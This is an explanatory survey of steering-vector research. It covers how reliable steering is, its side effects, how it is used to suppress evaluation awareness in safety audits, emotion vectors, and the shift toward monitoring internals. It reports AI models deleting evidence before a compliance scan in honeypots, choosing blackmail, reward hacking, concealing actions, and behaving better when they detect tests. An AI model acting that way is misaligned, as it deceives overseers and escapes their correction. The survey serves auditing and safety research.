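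The strength of a steering vector is a compromise, because a weak vector has no noticeable effect and a strong one makes the text incoherent. Normalisation partly explains the incoherence. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. If the stream has length 100 and the added vector is perpendicular to it with length 50, the total length becomes about 112, so rescaling shrinks the stream's original contents to 89% of their usual size. A vector of length 200 shrinks them to 45%, which leaves the model with a much weaker signal about the text so far.

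The side effects of steering can be small at moderate strengths. Nguyen and colleagues tried three strengths and got similar effects with each. At the middle strength, the share of looping or incoherent responses rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell by at most 7 points in any setting.

### When the average hides failures

Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a steering vector that works on average may still fail on many inputs, as Braun (2025) recounts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Even for those that did, the effect on individual inputs was often negligible and sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended. Vectors also tended to work less well when the prompts differed from the ones used to build them.

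Braun looked for the cause in 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector, was one measure that predicted success. Suppose the difference is (1, 0) for seven of ten pairs and (−1, 0) for the other three. The average is (0.4, 0), and the mean cosine similarity with it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Adding this vector would probably promote the behaviour on seven inputs and suppress it on three. If the preference for the target answer rose by 2 on each of the seven and fell by 2 on each of the three, it would still rise by 0.8 on average.

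The other measure was how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun projected every activation onto the steering direction and compared the gap between the group averages with the spread within each group. Groups whose averages are four standard deviations apart barely overlap, while groups only one standard deviation apart overlap heavily. Behaviours with better separation were easier to steer reliably.

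Changing the training prompts made less difference. Braun compared seven styles of prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions, but they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a model doesn't represent the behaviour along something close to a single straight line, so no choice of prompts would fix it. That is plausible, though the evidence is a correlation across multiple-choice questions in one fairly old model. Both measures are still useful as a warning, because anyone can compute them before steering.

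### A vector that transfers, in one model

Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer on a more practical problem. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Models often follow such a cue without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. That makes the chain of thought less useful for oversight. Steering was meant to make the models mention the cue.

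Steering worked consistently in only one of the three models, Gemma-3 12B. With the Stanford cue, it raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In Gemma-3 4B, the change was close to zero on all three benchmarks. In Qwen-3.5 9B, it was slightly positive on GPQA and close to zero on the other two.

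These figures are net changes. If steering makes 30 of 150 responses start mentioning the cue and 24 others stop, the net change is only 4 percentage points, even though 54 responses changed. Nguyen and colleagues saw several cases where large numbers of responses changed in both directions. Occhipinti and colleagues reported earlier that steering recovered up to 46% of unfaithful responses, but they counted responses that got worse separately, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

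Where steering worked, it transferred well. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector built with one cue worked about as well on a second cue as the vector built for that second cue, and the same was true across datasets. The size of the effect depended much more on the test setting than on the training setting. In Qwen, vectors built on BBH and MMLU had no benefit on those datasets but still helped on GPQA.

How the vectors were built made little difference either. One came from the model's own responses, one from templates that needed no responses, and two from gradient descent. One of the gradient-descent vectors was trained to make the model consider any hints in the problem, without naming a cue. On MMLU, all four vectors raised mentions by 24 to 28 points in Gemma-3 12B.

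On MMLU, steering raised mentions of the cue from 62% to 89%, while the share of answers that matched the cue went from 32% to 35%. So there is little sign that the vector raised mentions simply by making the model focus more on the cue, which would have made its answers worse. Among the answers that matched the cue, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%. The chain of thought therefore became more informative, though a response can also mention a cue that had no influence on the answer.

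Across the four GPQA cues, how accurately a probe detected mentions was unrelated to how well steering worked, which seems to conflict with Braun's result. But the probes were all only modestly better than chance, and four cues are too few to reveal anything but a strong relationship. Training a probe can also produce a direction quite different from the steering vector, whereas Braun measured separation along the vector itself.

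Three of the four cue vectors in Gemma-3 12B pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82. The fourth, built on BBH, did not align with the other three but produced similar behaviour. Two vectors can therefore have similar effects without representing the same thing, so it is risky to infer what a vector represents from what it does.

### Side effects on other behaviours

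Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured what else changes when someone steers for one goal. They tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 17 datasets in seven groups: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. For each steered goal, they calculated entanglement, the typical change on every dataset outside the target group:

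$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

$P$ is the set of those other datasets and $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If nine scores move by 1 point and one moves by 30, entanglement is 9.5, while the plain average is 3.9. The formula ignores the direction of a change, so an accidental improvement counts as much as an equally large drop.

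Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour degraded by 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2% throughout, so someone who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed nearly all of these changes.

The table divides the improvement on the target by the entanglement. A negative number means that the target itself got worse.

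| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA (adds the main axis of variation) | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
| LAT (adds directions at a series of layers) | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |
| DIM (removes a direction at every layer) | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
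| ACE (removes a direction and adds a fixed offset) | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |

Only two of the 15 hallucination ratios exceed 1, compared with 13 of the 15 bias ratios. No method improved the bias scores by as much as 20%, so the bias ratios look better partly because the side effects were small. No method was best everywhere. CAA, for example, had a good ratio for bias in Llama but made bias slightly worse in the other two models.

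Steering against hallucination also had opposite side effects in different models, moving Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Siu and colleagues describe the side effects of successful hallucination steering as generally minimal, but their examples include large swings in political views and implicit bias. Steering for harmless aims has weakened models' safety behaviour in several studies, including Siu and colleagues' study and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026).

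### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Auditors also use steering to learn how a model would behave if it didn't detect that it was being tested. A model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, called evaluation awareness, can make safety tests hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

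Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in the model's 2025 system card, its published report on how it tested the model. The researchers chose 14 vectors, ten of which were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Because each of these four came from a single pair, incidental effects of wording were not averaged out.

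They subtracted each vector at every token position and ran several tests. The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that seem to give a model a chance to do something wrong unnoticed.

| Test | Said it was a test (unsteered) | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the vector |
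| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector reduced how often the model said it was being tested, but only some increased misaligned actions. Even with the most effective vector, the model behaved slightly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of cases. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and behaved worse than Sonnet 4 with some vectors.

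Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and that training had also improved that behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising them. The dependence need not involve deception, since suspecting a test might remind the model of its principles. Even without steering, the activity of four of the features predicted misaligned actions in the earlier snapshot, including among responses that didn't mention a test. This is some evidence that the features matter when nobody intervenes on them, but the prediction was only slightly better than chance.

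The same results could come from damage to the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, a compliance scan is about to expose the assistant's misconduct, and the unsteered model refuses to delete the evidence. With one vector suppressed, it deletes the files while working through routine tasks, without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that this lack of discussion is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves, and that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning. The researchers tuned the steering strength by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts, but this wouldn't exclude fluent text from a model whose reasoning was impaired.

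To check whether any strong disturbance would do the same, they also subtracted ten randomly chosen features. These reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions. So not every strong disturbance has the same effect, but ten is a small sample. If one random feature in twenty could cause misaligned actions, a sample of ten would include none of them 60% of the time. The random features had the same length as the ten chosen features, but the four vectors made from pairs of texts varied in length, so the control doesn't match them as well.

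In longer audits, where another AI system played out scenarios with the model, the strongest vectors again had clearly larger effects than random features. The added misbehaviour was mostly passive compliance with harmful instructions. Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one vector, which contrasts testing with conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The steered model behaved worse than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but better than Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects.

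Independent evidence suggests that this kind of steering can reveal how a model behaves outside tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector made it act during evaluation as if it were deployed. Because the researchers had trained the difference into the model, they knew how it should behave when steered. But a harmless coding habit is much simpler than a disposition to behave ethically, so success here doesn't guarantee success in an alignment audit.

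### Unrelated vectors with equally large effects

Bloom's Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a large model with public weights, in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. The team steered every layer at once in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. It also tested the model on mathematics and the use of software tools, to check that steering hadn't severely impaired its abilities.

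Its control vectors came from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with testing or ethics. In one pair, someone placed a book on either the bottom or the top shelf. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the report, the vector from this pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually produced blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf produced none, but many remarks about being in an evaluation. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect, and sometimes reversed it.

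This undermines a step in the audit's reasoning. Suppose suppressing a "testing" vector raises the blackmail rate from 0% to 30%. An auditor needs to know that vectors with other meanings would not have done the same before attributing the rise to reduced awareness of testing. If a vector about bookshelves also raises the rate to 30%, the auditor can no longer conclude that the "testing" vector worked because of what it means. A null result also becomes harder to interpret, since a model might seem unaffected only because the auditor chose an ineffective vector or strength.

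Evaluation awareness may still matter despite this finding. The bookshelf vector changed blackmail as well as remarks about testing, in the direction one would expect if awareness restrains bad behaviour. It may have affected awareness in an unexpected way. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

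The two teams' controls probably differed so much because the teams chose their vectors differently. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so adding it barely changes most of the features the model uses. The difference between the activations for two real sentences lies along directions in which activations naturally vary, so it is more likely to affect later layers. A random sparse autoencoder feature is somewhere in between, because training fits it to real activations but it may be inactive in most contexts. Steering all the layers of a different model could also explain some of the gap.

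*SteerCheck* (2026) makes the same criticism of random directions. Researchers often call a vector specific to a concept if it has a larger effect than random vectors of equal length, but most random vectors are nearly perpendicular to it. The paper recommends comparing vectors at strengths that disturb the model equally, using controls built by the same procedure as the target, and reporting how closely each control aligns with the target. The bookshelf vector was built by the same procedure as its target, unlike a direction drawn from random numbers.

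The choice of control affects how to read *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, which used 270 pairs of prompts to build a vector that contrasts automated grading with human evaluation. In two of three scenarios, steering Qwen3.6-27B towards automated grading made it more misaligned, and steering it the other way made it less so. A commenter repeated part of the work, though they described their attempt as rushed. The power-seeking score rose from 19 to 33 with the original vector and to 24 with a random one. A version of the vector that isolated the type of evaluator raised the score to 42, while one that isolated the grading criterion lowered it to 13. Comparing parts of the vector is more informative than the random control.

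Evaluation awareness may also be more than one quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases where Qwen3-32B wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it wrote that the user was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first kind of case, across all the steering conditions tested. A vector that reduced both kinds of statement could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which it reduced more. The UK team's early results suggest that changing the model's interpretation of a test's purpose may work at least as well as hiding the test.

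Remarks about testing are an incomplete measure. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never made such remarks in scenarios designed to elicit misaligned actions. An auditor can't confirm that steering worked by looking for a drop in remarks that were already rare.

### Emotions or situations

The same problem of interpretation affects vectors named after emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues derived vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories the model had written about each one. Anthropic then applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in a system card in April 2026. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes those results and proposes a different explanation.

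Steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased destructive actions when it used software tools, while steering it towards negative emotions made it deliberate more and act destructively less. Steering with vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism also reduced destructive actions. In a separate analysis, activity along the "desperation" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell when it found a way forward, even if that was a reward hack (a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the task).

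One reading is that the model has functional emotions, internal states that influence its behaviour roughly as emotions influence people's. Peiris suggests that the vectors may instead track the situation, such as having few options left or a clear plan. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would also capture the situation of being stuck. This would explain why paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a trait, have similar effects, since both fit a situation that calls for care. It would also explain why vectors for hope and satisfaction became active as the model presented an incorrect proof, since the model was presenting finished work, whether or not the work was right.

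Peiris's argument from steering is less convincing. In Sonnet 4.5, adding the desperation vector increased reward hacking without making the text sound desperate. Suppressing the "calm" vector also increased reward hacking, but the text became visibly agitated. Peiris argues that real desperation should show in the writing. But an internal state could affect decisions without affecting tone, and the definition of functional emotions doesn't rule that out. The paper later cites the desperation result as a change in tone without a change in behaviour, the reverse of what it reported earlier. The situational account can also be made to fit almost any result after the fact, a fault Peiris finds in the emotional account.

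The two accounts imply different interventions. If desperation drives reward hacking, steering towards calm should reduce it. If the desperation vector only reflects that the model is stuck, steering might change the tone but leave the model just as likely to cheat. Peiris proposes a test using two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic's card reports sparse autoencoder features for those episodes, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but no emotion vectors. If emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were active, monitoring emotion vectors would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

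A feature for unsafe code had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with its nearest emotion vectors. That is well above chance, but each of those vectors alone accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. All 171 emotion vectors together could account for much more. There is no equivalent figure for the concealment features.

### From explaining models to monitoring them

Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason Lindsey gives is that developers increasingly need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it as it happens. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar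 move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Anthropic also made the change because written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes internal evidence more valuable, but it also makes steering audits harder to check, because the Sonnet 4.5 experiments relied on the model's own remarks to confirm that its awareness had fallen.

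Lindsey's team is putting more effort into monitoring for misalignment that models don't express and into tracing the causes of particular incidents. Monitoring only reads activations, so it can't push a model into an unnatural state as steering can, though its interpretations can still be wrong. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
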